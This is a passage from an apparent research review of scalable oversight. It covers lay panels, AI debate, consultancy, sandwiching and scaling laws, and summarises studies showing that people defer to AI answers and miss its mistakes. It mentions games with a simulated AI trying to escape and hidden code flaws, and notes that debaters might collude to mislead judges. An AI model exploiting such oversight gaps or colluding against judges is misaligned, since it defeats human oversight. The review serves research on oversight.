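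Groups can protect dissent by assigning someone to argue against the favoured option. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with such a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed freely, but had more personal conflict. According to the paper, the benefit may be smaller when members' own information points more firmly to the wrong answer. An advocate can make people defend their view but can't supply a fact that another member hasn't shared.

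Finally, discussion adds little unless members have different information. In the news experiments, large panels did better when each member had searched for evidence than when everyone had reviewed the same links. Keeping the groups separate helps similarly, because an error that spreads through one group doesn't reach the others.

Some groups also learn which members to follow. In simulations, *Dynamical networks of influence in small group discussions* found that averaging works better than discussion when members are similarly skilled, but that discussion eventually does better when skills are mixed, because members find out who performs best. They can only find this out over repeated tasks where they see who was right, whereas a jury decides one case and usually never learns the answer.

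### When nobody can follow the proof

Suppose an AI system gives a panel of laypeople a long proof in advanced mathematics that none of them can fully follow. Even if one member happens to be right about whether the proof is valid, Laughlin's conditions fail because the panel lacks the shared concepts, she can't explain why she is right, and the others couldn't recognise a correct explanation. The validity of the whole proof is then a question of judgment for the panel, and the majority or the most confident member is likely to win.

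Some objections to the proof may still be demonstrable. A member might notice that one line contradicts an earlier one, or that the proof covers only even numbers when the claim is about all numbers, and she can show the others where. Members can't show each other that the proof is free of errors in the same way, because no single passage establishes that.

Discussion is potentially much better than voting separately at catching flawed claims. Suppose five judges each have an independent 20% chance of noticing the flaw in a proof. A majority will notice it 6% of the time. If any judge who notices it can convince the others, the panel will catch it 67% of the time.

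That gain depends on the panel being able to tell good objections from bad ones. Suppose each judge also has a 10% chance of raising a mistaken objection to a sound proof. The objection does no harm if the other judges can see the mistake. But if they can't, and the panel rejects any proof with an unanswered objection, it will reject 41% of sound proofs. The panel would accept fewer flawed proofs, but partly because it had become more doubtful of all proofs, sound or not, an effect that opposing experts had in some mock trials.

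A persuasive but invalid reply can also lead the panel to drop a valid objection. For example, some of the Delaware mock jurors repeated the prosecutor's mistaken argument about the DNA evidence to their colleagues. Panel members can't tell an argument that only seems conclusive from one that is. They can't rely on their growing confidence either, since the students in Zurich also became more confident as they converged.

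A panel in this position should therefore let one judge's objection overturn a majority if the other members can check it for themselves. If they can't, agreement reached by talking adds little evidence, and the private votes from before the discussion are a better guide to how uncertain the panel is.

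## How well does one lay judge check a stronger AI system?

A panel of laypeople can catch an AI system's mistake only if at least one member notices it. Experiments in which one person checks a more knowledgeable system suggest that individuals don't often notice mistakes. They are usually about as accurate as the system, because they accept most of its answers, right or wrong. People judge better when a second system argues the other side, but the best results come from tasks in which the judge can't see a relevant document, rather than tasks that require a skill the judge lacks.

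### Sandwiching

In the full version of Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching design, laypeople may question, instruct or retrain a more knowledgeable model until they are satisfied with its work. Experts then score the work, and if they find faults, the researchers change the method and start again. The goal is a method that works the first time without expert help, because no expert will be able to score a system that outperforms all experts.

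Bowman and colleagues ran a simpler experiment in 2022. Participants could only chat with the model, and an answer key replaced the experts. Five people answered 100 exam questions, many on specialised subjects, and five others answered 100 questions about short stories that they had only five minutes to read. Each question had four options.

| Share of correct answers | Exam questions | Story questions |
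|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model scored clearly higher than both the model alone and people alone. But the results leave out one person from each group of five, because those two outscored the model on their own (84% and 89%). Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which real supervisors wouldn't. Access to the model raised confidence more than accuracy. On the exam questions, average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, while accuracy rose from 57% to 75%.

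In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) went back to the transcripts to see where the improvement came from. On the exam questions, people sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they didn't. They were most accurate when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

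A rough calculation shows that this could explain the whole result. If people know some answers and guess among four options on the rest, a score of 57.2% means they know about 43%. Suppose they answer those questions themselves and accept the model's answers to the other 57%, where it is right 57.2% of the time. They would score 75.6%, almost exactly what Bowman's participants scored, without catching any of the model's mistakes on questions they didn't already know.

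The message counts are weaker evidence than the calculation, since people ask more about questions they find hard. The story questions also showed no such pattern. There, participants could check the model's answers by asking for a quotation and looking it up in the text. On the exam questions they had only their own knowledge, which helps less as models improve, and a judge who uses this strategy adds nothing once the model knows everything the judge knows.

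### Sixteen hours of research

In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people far more time and let them look things up. They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each judged 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery, and translation of Lojban, an artificial language. Each question had two possible answers, and the researchers had reworded the questions or written new ones so that nobody could find the answers by searching for the exact text.

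Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. The researchers had told them that GPT-4 was right most of the time but not always. They then read GPT-4's answer and revised their estimate. After researching the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI, they gave a final estimate. Half of the participants also received six questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.

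GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, so a participant who accepted every answer would have scored 75%. After about 16 hours of research each, participants with the research questions scored 73% on average and those without them scored 74%, so neither group did better than if they had accepted every answer.

These scores don't prove that participants accepted every answer. Someone who caught four of the 12 wrong answers but also rejected four of the 36 right ones would score 75% too. But participants' confidence suggests that they usually missed the mistakes. On average, research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong.

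Participants were somewhat sensitive to whether an answer was right, since their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. The research questions seem to have reduced this sensitivity. Participants who received them gained less confidence in right answers than those who didn't, but just as much in wrong ones.

In their written explanations, many participants said they had found nothing to contradict the model and took this as support, which is reasonable up to a point. Suppose a search exposes one in five of the model's wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. Someone who starts out 75% confident and finds nothing should then be 79% confident. But average confidence in the wrong answers should fall to about 63%, because a fifth of the searches reveal the mistake. In the experiment, it rose, so unless participants initially trusted GPT-4 too little, they treated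 a failed search as stronger evidence than it was. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes.

The participants also had a hard task. For each of GPT-4's 12 wrong answers, an expert judged which of the six research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. On average, only 39% were. Every wrong answer had at least one useful question, but participants had only 20 minutes and no training in surgery, so they had no good way of knowing which questions were useful.

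An earlier experiment by the same team tried to counter the bias directly. Its 192 participants chatted with a model before answering, and half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This half scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others and 75% for the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in an extended version of *Confirmation bias*, add that reading both arguments improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong. It therefore made people less deferential, but they would still have scored higher overall by always accepting the model's answer.

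### Which mistakes do people catch?

People who haven't seen an AI system's answer correctly answer a fair number of questions that the system gets wrong. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 paid raters on tasks that resemble oversight, such as checking facts, spotting deception by a model and recognising unsafe plans. It compared the most common answer from three raters per item with the answer from Anthropic's model Sonnet. The raters were right on 62.5% of the items and Sonnet on 65.3%, but on 12.7% only the raters were right. Someone who always knew whether to believe the raters or Sonnet would have scored 78.0%.

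The researchers then showed raters the model's three most likely answers, with a short reason for each. Their accuracy hardly changed overall, but they were now right on different items:

| Raters' accuracy | Without assistance | With the model's three answers |
|---|---|---|
| Items Sonnet got right | 76% | 84% |
| Items Sonnet got wrong | 37% | 21% |
| All items | 62.5% | 61.7% |

The figure in the second row is the important one for someone using people to catch a model's errors, and it fell by almost half. Accuracy also fell, from 89.7% to 81.2%, on detailed plans that would have led an AI agent to do something unsafe.

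Shi and colleagues had tried to keep raters from deferring to the model by listing the answers in random order and hiding the model's confidence, but this didn't help much. When the model's first choice was wrong but another listed answer was right, raters picked the right one only 11% of the time on a test of lying and 16% of the time on one about values. The researchers caution that they did not design the comparison to establish cause and effect. The assistant also couldn't search the web, while Sonnet could on some of the factual items, so some of the decline may reflect worse advice.

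An earlier study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), found the same pattern on questions about which the AI was unsure. Raters' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3% when they saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model's suggestions were correct. Where they weren't, it rose by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance.

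AI assistance can work better if it leaves out the AI's verdict. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check 1,918 factual sentences written by Google's Gemini. An individual rater was right 75.1% of the time, and a fact-checking AI with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where this AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the raters' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

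The researchers then tried ten kinds of assistance on the sentences left to people. When raters saw the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence, they relied on it too much. When they saw only the search results and quotations it had found, they did better where the AI was right and no worse where it was wrong, and the combined accuracy reached 91.3%. This is one of the few cases where people clearly improved on a more accurate AI. The improvement depended on the AI's confidence being a good guide to where human help was needed, and on evidence that an ordinary reader could understand. As raters gained experience, the quotations eventually stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of assistance did harm.

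People with relevant training also struggle to spot an AI's mistakes. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers to judge AI-written assertions, which are statements about what should be true at some point in a program. The programmers recognized 74% of the correct assertions as correct but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect, and they were about equally confident in both cases.

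### Trust without feedback

Goldman thought a track record might be a novice's best evidence about an expert. But a judge who works with an AI system for weeks gets a useful record only if they find out which of its answers were right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of having that information.

Participants first answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for. Depending on the participant, it argued for the right answer in all, half, or none of the first four conversations. The fifth conversation tested how much participants trusted it by then.

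People who learned the correct answer after each conversation adjusted well to the assistant's accuracy. They switched to its view 67% of the time if it had always been right before, and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. People who got no feedback were no more careful with the always-wrong assistant. They switched to its view 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the always-right one.

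People supervising a system that knows more than they do are mostly in this second position. Bowman's participants, by contrast, saw the correct answer after every question. This may have helped them learn when to trust the model, although their accuracy improved by only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the experiment.

Jones and colleagues also found that assistants persuaded people of the truth more easily than of a falsehood only when people were already very confident in their own answer. People trusted AI advisers more than human ones, siding with the AI advisers 83% of the time and the human advisers 65% of the time.

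AI advice can also hide a judge's uncertainty from others. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which people with access to AI advice stopped saying that they didn't know and gave answers that were more often wrong, with more confidence. Financial stakes made people more willing to admit ignorance but did not significantly change the effect of the advice. A panel that combines such judges' votes would lose the information that some of them were guessing.

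### Debate over a hidden story

In all of these experiments, the judge had to find the AI's mistakes. In debate, a second AI system has a reason to point them out. Early tests of debate used questions about short science-fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judges had not. The debaters could quote from the story, and software confirmed that the quotations were genuine.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used human debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, as stand-ins for future AI systems. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy, in which a single expert argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the debater with the right answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In a third of them, the judge ended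 the debate too early for anyone to correct the reasoning behind the verdict. With GPT-4 in place of the human experts, debate was no better than consultancy.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported much better results a few months later, with stronger models. Human judges who had not read the whole story were right 60% of the time with no help, 78% after consultancy and 88% after debate. People who read the whole story score about 89%. But the judges were the 21 people, out of 30 trained, who agreed most with one another and explained their decisions best, so they were not a random group of laypeople.

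In tests with AI models as judges, Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the experts were. More persuasive consultants made the judges less accurate, but more persuasive debaters made them more accurate, because persuasive skill helped the debater with the right answer more than its opponent. Debate can keep working as AI systems improve only if persuasive skill continues to favor the right answer.

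But a hidden story is an unusual kind of expertise gap. The judges could read and reason as well as the task required, so a quotation that contradicted one side could settle the question. Given enough time, the debaters could close the gap by revealing the whole story. A layperson judging an argument about surgery, by contrast, may have every relevant document and still not know which side they support. More quotations would not necessarily help, and software cannot confirm that an inference is sound by matching it to a text.

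In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used weaker AI models as judges on nine tasks. In some tasks a text was hidden from the judge, while others, such as mathematics and logic, had no hidden text. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but when no text was hidden, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

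Another test used *open* consultancy, in which the AI argues for the answer it favours. Judges were about equally convinced whether that answer was right or wrong. When a second AI argued against the answer, judges rejected right answers slightly more often and wrong answers much more often.

### Debates about disputed facts

Judges outside the laboratory often have an opinion before a debate begins. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. They judged factual claims about the disease, such as how well cloth masks block the virus compared with surgical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and could cite reference sources. The last two rows below divide the consultancy sessions by whether the consultant was arguing for the right answer:

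| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63% | 70% |
| Consultancy, all sessions | 61% | 60% |
| Consultant argued for the right answer | 62% | 84% |
| Consultant argued for the wrong answer | 61% | 37% |

Debate improved accuracy by about seven percentage points among both people with mainstream views and sceptics. It had a clear advantage over consultancy in the mainstream group, who became less accurate after talking to a consultant. Among sceptics, the advantage was smaller and could be due to chance.

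The judges accepted the AI consultant's answer 84% of the time when it was right and 63% of the time when it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell the difference. But of the judges who started with the right answer and heard a consultant argue against it, only 49% kept it.

The comparison also depends heavily on making the consultant wrong half the time. If judges reacted in the same way to a consultant that was right 70% of the time, they would be right about 70% of the time too, as they were after debate. With a consultant that was right 90% of the time, they would score 79%, which is better than after debate but worse than if they accepted all its answers. Judges would still be right more often after debate in the cases where the AI's preferred answer was wrong.

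For this reason, Recchia and colleagues argue that researchers should compare new methods with open consultancy. They knew of no published test with human judges and a leading AI model as the consultant in which another method had outperformed open consultancy.

A newer experiment used more capable debaters and hid no text from the judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about unfamiliar technologies, such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life". They balanced the groups so that about half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate, but was effectively unchanged after consultancy (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

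Debate can correct judges' mistaken beliefs even when they have no special access to the facts. But the judges began below chance, which left more room for improvement, and ended only a little above it, at 57.6% accuracy. With about 100 people in each of the study's five human experiments, that result is not clearly better than guessing between two answers.

### Non-programmers judging code

Researchers at New York University tried to test debate across a wider gap, with judges who couldn't program. The judges saw a short program, an input and two possible outputs, and had to choose which output the program would produce. They could use a search engine. Either two AI models each argued for a different output, or one model argued for an output chosen at random.

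The team ran two small pilots, each with five judges, ten debates and ten consultancies, and then dropped the project. On easy problems, GPT-4 Turbo could not argue competently for a wrong answer. The researchers switched to harder problems and Claude 3 Opus, but the models made too many mistakes arguing either side. Judges often did well in consultancy because the dishonest consultant was unconvincing, so the experiment could not show whether debate protects people from a convincing one.

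The failure is weak evidence against debate, and the models are now old. But it does show that a good test of a real skill gap needs an AI that understands the problem well enough to defend the right answer and to make a plausible case for the wrong one. Otherwise, judges may score well only because the false arguments are weak. The judges also made little use of the search engine, opening less than one page per session on average, although they could have asked the models what to look up.

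### What happens as the gap widens?

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how oversight changes as the expertise gap between the judge and the AI system grows. They had AI models of different strengths play four games, each with a guard and an opponent trying to defeat it. In one, the guard judges a debate. In the others, it looks for a hidden flaw in a computer program, a secret enemy among a group of players, or signs that a simulated AI is trying to escape.

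The researchers gave each model a rating in each role, using the Elo system from chess. A guard with rating G beats an opponent with rating H with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

A guard rated equal to its opponent has a 50% chance of winning, and a guard rated 400 points lower has a 9% chance. The researchers compared these ratings with each model's general ability, taken from a public ranking of chatbots. In most cases, a model's rating in a game stayed level or rose steadily with its general ability. The rate of increase differed between the two roles.

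In the main debate test, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters did not win more often. That makes sense because a stronger debater with the wrong answer also faces a stronger opponent. When the task involved flaws hidden in code, by contrast, attackers gained more from general ability than guards did. Stronger attackers more often wrote flaws that worked, but they were no better at hiding them.

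One proposed way to cross a wide gap is to divide it into steps. A trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. Every step must succeed, so adding steps makes each one easier but creates more chances to fail. Suppose the target is 400 points stronger than the first guard, and the rules of the game give guards a 300-point advantage:

| Number of steps | Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
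|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 36% |
| 2 | 64% | 41% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |

Two steps are better than one or four in this example. Engels and colleagues worked out the best number of steps for each of their games. With a gap of 400 points in general ability, the chance of success was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for finding the secret enemy, 10.0% for flaws in code and 9.4% for the simulated escape. These chances fell further when the supervised system was stronger.

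These percentages apply to simplified games, and the debate figure assumes that the two debaters oppose each other, though advanced systems might cooperate to mislead the judge. All the guards were AI models. Researchers can replace a weak model with a better one but can't do the same with a person, so the gap between people and AI systems widens as the systems improve.

People and models may also react differently to the same kind of argument. In Carro's experiments, debate made people more accurate, but its effect on AI judges varied by model. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a decline that narrowly missed statistical significance. A curve fitted to AI judges' verdicts may therefore not reliably predict how well a layperson would do at the same capability gap.

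## Does a panel of lay judges do better than one at judging AI debates?

Most tests of AI debate use one judge at a time. Carro and colleagues tested both single judges and panels. Single judges went from 41.3% to 57.6% correct after reading a debate. Panels of three people who voted after a debate were right 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% when votes were weighted by confidence. This is a small improvement over single judges, and discussion did not increase it.

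### The design

The researchers picked ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as 3D-printed organs and images of black holes. For each development, they wrote ten pairs of specific statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated each pair. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words.

Participants first chose between two general statements, such as that humans have, or have not, built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two specific statements, rated their confidence, read the debate and chose again. The false specific statement always fitted the false general one. In this example, the false one was that the United States researched supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s and gave up, which is plausible to someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never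 worked. The true one was that the country banned such flights, which held back an existing market.

About half of the judges in each experiment held the false general belief, so the researchers could measure how often debate misleads people who were right and how often it corrects people who were wrong. This balance also explains why the judges' initial accuracy was near or below the 50% expected from guessing. In the main debate experiment, judges with the false general belief picked the true specific statement 20% of the time before the debate, compared with 62% for judges with the true belief.

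Participants agreed not to look anything up. Anyone could have looked up the claims, for example by searching for "Concorde" to settle the supersonic question, so the experiment only imitates judging claims that nobody can look up. The researchers wrote the statements from sources such as NASA material, but no outside expert checked them.

### Results for people

The study analysed data from 507 people in five experiments. In three of them, people first read a debate alone. In one of these three, groups of two to four people then discussed the claim in a chat room for three to ten minutes. In another, each person discussed it with two AI models.

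| | Verdicts | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy, one judge | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one judge | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, people who would later talk to each other | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Their discussion | 127 | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, people who would later talk to two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| Their discussion | 105 | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Debate, majority vote of three | 72 | 43.1% | 62.5% |
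| Debate, confidence-weighted vote of three | 72 | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Reading a debate helped individual laypeople by about ten points across three experiments, raising the share of correct answers among 324 people from 48.5% to 58.6%. Of those who changed their answer, 58 switched to the correct one and 25 switched away from it, a split that chance would rarely produce. The 16-point gain for single judges was the largest of the three. The other two groups gained 11 and 4 points, and neither gain was statistically significant alone.

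Part of this seems to carry over to related questions. In another experiment, people read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a second claim on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, but with 89 people that is not clearly better than guessing.

The groups showed no benefit from discussion. Six people switched to the right answer and seven switched away from it, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71 out of 100. Everyone in a group had read the same debate, so nobody had new facts to share or could prove a point by looking it up. Earlier research on groups would lead us to expect little benefit under those conditions. Consultancy also raised confidence, from 57 to 73, without improving accuracy.

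### Does voting add anything?

This study simulated its panel votes. After collecting the data, the researchers sorted 216 of the 324 people into 72 trios who had read a debate on the same claim, and worked out how each trio's majority would have voted. Both kinds of vote improved significantly between the first answer and the second. That comparison shows that debate helps panels, but not whether panels judge better than individuals.

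The trios gained 19 points, while their members gained only 13. Majority voting alone could account for the difference, because it exaggerates whatever lean the members have. If each member went from 45.4% to 58.4% and the three voted independently, the trio would go from 43.1% to 62.5%, exactly as in the table. So the larger gain doesn't mean that the trios learned more from the debates.

After reading a debate, the trios were right 62.5% of the time, about four points more than the 58.6% for single judges in the same three experiments. Condorcet's formula predicts 62.8% for a majority vote of three independent judges with that accuracy, so voting seems to have helped about as much as expected. Carro and colleagues also give a pooled accuracy of 61.3% for single judges who had read a debate, which would predict 66.7% for trios, but that figure isn't specific to the three experiments behind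 the trios.

Weighting votes by confidence increased the number of correct trios by only two, from 45 to 47. With so few trios, the true accuracy of the weighted vote could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 75%. Sorting the same people into different trios could also have changed the result. Averaging over thousands of random sortings would remove that source of luck without requiring new participants.

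Confidence was more useful for deciding which verdicts to trust. Among judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more after the debate, 74% were right. At 85 or more, 75% were right, but only 28% of judges were that confident.

### When most of the panel starts out wrong

The trios' accuracy varied widely with their members' initial beliefs. In half of the trios, most members began with the true belief about the topic, and a plain vote after the debate was right 83.3% of the time. In the other half, most began with the false belief, and the vote was right 41.7% of the time. That was roughly double their accuracy before the debate (19.4%), but still below the 50% expected from guessing.

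Judges' starting beliefs limit what a bigger panel could achieve. Across the three experiments, people who started with the true belief ended up right 70% of the time, and people who started with the false one 44%. The following estimates assume that judges are independent and claims are equally hard. If half of the public holds the false belief, a random judge is right 57% of the time and the majority of 101 judges about 93% of the time. If nine in ten people hold it, a random judge is right 47% of the time and the majority of 101 judges only about 25%. Once more than about 77% of people start out wrong, adding judges makes the majority less accurate.

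Someone using a large panel would therefore want to know what share of people hold the relevant misconception. The balanced design fixed that share at one half, so its averages don't show how well a panel drawn from the public would judge any particular claim.

### Is 65% good enough?

A panel that is wrong on one claim in three is not reliable enough to make the final decision on anything important, and replacing a good AI system's answers with the panel's verdicts would make the system worse.

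A panel could still be useful as a cheap filter. Suppose a system gives 100 answers, of which 90 are right, and a second system argues against each one. A panel that judges right and wrong answers correctly 65% of the time would reject, on average, 6.5 of the 10 wrong answers and 31.5 of the 90 right ones. The answers it accepted would be 94% correct, up from 90%. Experts who reviewed the 38 rejected answers would find 6.5 mistakes, compared with 3.8 if they reviewed 38 answers chosen at random.

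So the panel would make the experts' time 1.7 times as productive. That is useful if lay judges are cheap, experts are scarce and a missed error is tolerable. But 3.5 of the ten mistakes would still get through, which is far too many if a plan could do irreversible harm.

### People and AI models on one panel

In the mixed discussions, each person exchanged messages with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, which argued for opposite answers. Nine people switched to the correct answer and six switched away from it, which is at most weak evidence of a benefit. The AI models became less accurate as they talked, falling from 98.8% to 88.4% correct when instructed to hold the true belief and from 32.6% to 24.4% when instructed to hold the false one. The researchers scored each member's answer rather than a joint verdict, so the experiment can't show whether a majority vote in a mixed panel would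 correct its members' mistakes.

Other researchers have combined people and AI models without letting them talk, with better results. Abels and Lenaerts (2025), in *Wisdom from Diversity*, asked both to judge whether news headlines were real or altered. To make the altered ones, the experimenters had swapped the group in the headline, for example men for women. The average person was right 55% of the time and the average AI model 61%. The researchers compared groups of eight, first with a simple average and then with weights fitted separately to headlines about age, ethnicity and gender:

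| Group of eight | Simple average | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|
| People | 61.1% | 74.9% |
| AI models chosen at random | 65.2% | 70.1% |
| People and random AI models | 64.1% | 77.7% |
| AI models with the best exam scores | 65.4% | 75.2% |
| People and those AI models | 67.8% | 81.3% |

People were individually less accurate than AI models, but combining their judgments helped more because their mistakes overlapped less. On a scale where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means the greatest possible overlap, pairs of people averaged 0.39 and pairs of AI models averaged 0.86. With a simple average, adding people to a panel of AI models helped only when the models were strong. The big improvements came from the fitted weights, which again require similar questions with known answers.

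Doctors and AI models complement each other too. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) combined diagnoses from physicians and five AI models on 2,133 written cases. Mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only physicians or only models. When a model left the right diagnosis off its list of five, an individual physician still named it in 30% to 38% of cases. A less accurate judge can therefore correct a more accurate one's mistakes if he or she knows different things. But the models date from around 2024, and the physicians had medical training, so the result doesn't show that laypeople know enough to do the same.

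*The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) tests a simpler arrangement, in which a person and an AI model judge separately and a second person decides if they disagree. Across six datasets, including medical diagnosis, deepfakes and forecasting, the value of this arrangement depended on how much human and AI errors overlapped.

The procedure always gives the same verdict as a majority vote of two people and the AI, so it is easy to work out when the people help. They overrule the AI only when both disagree with it. If each person is right with probability h and all errors are independent, the procedure beats the AI alone only if the AI's accuracy is below

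h² / (h² + (1 − h)²).

Lay judges are right 58.6% of the time after a debate (h = 0.586), which puts the limit at 67%. At h = 0.75, the limit is 90%. Two judges with the 58.6% accuracy should therefore not be able to overrule an AI model that is right 90% of the time, at least not on every question.

One way around this is to give people only the questions the AI is unsure about, as Jain and colleagues did with factual sentences. In their study, a majority vote, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, raised accuracy only from 75.1% to 80.6%, which was still below the AI checker's accuracy. Five raters whose errors were independent would have reached about 90%. The raters evidently found many of the same sentences hard, which limited the benefit of voting.

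### Panels made up of AI models

People are slow and expensive, so developers would prefer AI judges if they worked as well. Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to panels of weaker AI models. Most of the models already had the facts. Without further instructions, five commercial models judging alone were right between 79% and 96% of the time after a debate, well above the human panels' accuracy. So the researchers created disagreement by instructing each judge to hold either the true or the false belief about the topic, with one more judge on one side than on the other in every panel.

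| AI panel | Before debate | After debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, voting | 50.5% | 53.8% | |
| Seven copies, voting | 52.5% | 56.3% | |
| Three copies, discussing | 51.1% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| Seven copies, discussing | 50.5% | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| Three copies, required to agree | 50.8% | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| Three judges from a mix of models, discussing | 59.9% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
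| Seven judges from a mix of models, discussing | 61.3% | 58.3% | 64.3% |

Panels of seven judges did not do significantly better than panels of three under any procedure. Debate didn't significantly improve any of these panels, even with votes weighted by confidence.

Requiring agreement lowered accuracy by five points, mostly in panels that had started with a correct majority. However, the researchers counted the 4.1% of panels that never agreed as wrong, so much of the drop may come from panels that reached no verdict. Failing to reach a verdict is less dangerous than making a confident mistake, because a supervisor could send the case to someone else.

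Discussion clearly helped only the mixed panels of seven. They lost three points during the debate and gained six from discussion, finishing three points above where they had started. Members of the mixed panels, unlike those of the uniform ones, differed from each other in both model and invented background, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

The most worrying result is that outnumbered judges in uniform panels of seven abandoned a correct answer more often than they adopted one. Those given the true belief abandoned a correct answer 16.5% of the time, while those given the false belief moved to the correct answer 8.6% of the time. In mixed panels the pattern reversed, with rates of 11.1% and 27.8% respectively. The difference between uniform and mixed panels was statistically clear with seven judges but not with three.

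Carro and colleagues suggest that false positions may be more persuasive when the judges are alike. Another possibility is that judges given the false belief were following instructions, since their prompts told them to rely on the assigned belief and the arguments and to ignore what they otherwise knew. Rahman and colleagues also gave AI judges human backgrounds and beliefs, and those judges reached 78.5% accuracy after debate, compared with 70.1% for people.

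### The best AI judges make the same mistakes

Panels of ordinary AI judges also give disappointing results, which the instructions can't explain. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), AI juries that used their members' median score did not significantly beat their best member on any of seven sets of material.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, looked for the cause in shared errors. Their judges picked the better of two AI responses. The main panel had ten judges, made from five small open models with two styles of prompt each. The average correlation between their errors was 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges.

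More capable models shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on a set of 400 pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. A majority vote of three independent judges with 92% accuracy would be right 98% of the time, but the majority vote of these three was right 93.3% of the time. Leading models from different developers had errors about as similar as those of three Gemini models, so choosing models from different developers did not help.

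Strong and weak models, by contrast, made nearly unrelated errors (a correlation of 0.07). Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small ones, creating a panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, compared with 1.4 for the three-model panel. On the first set of pairs, the larger panel was 91.5% accurate, which was lower than the three strong models. On a second set, about safety, the strong models were individually right only 71% of the time. The mixed panel scored 71.3% on this set and the three strong models together scored 68.0%, a difference of ten pairs out of 300. Adding weaker judges with different errors improves accuracy when the strong judges are often wrong, but reduces it when they are usually right.

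Laypeople on a panel of strong AI models would be in much the same position. Their votes could help only on items where the models are wrong together, and on those items the laypeople would usually be outnumbered. In Kohli's panel, all nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. One person who saw the mistake would have been outvoted nine to one each time. To benefit from that person, a panel has to recheck an item when even one member objects, which a majority vote doesn't allow.

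## Can a hard claim be split into checks that laypeople can perform?

A lay panel that can't judge an AI system's whole argument may still be able to judge small pieces of it, such as whether two sessions in a timetable overlap. A few such checks can be enough to trust the whole if a false claim would fail many of the possible checks and people can do each one reliably. The method works badly if a single flaw that nobody can find could make the claim false, or if the pieces are themselves matters of judgement.

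### Interactive proofs

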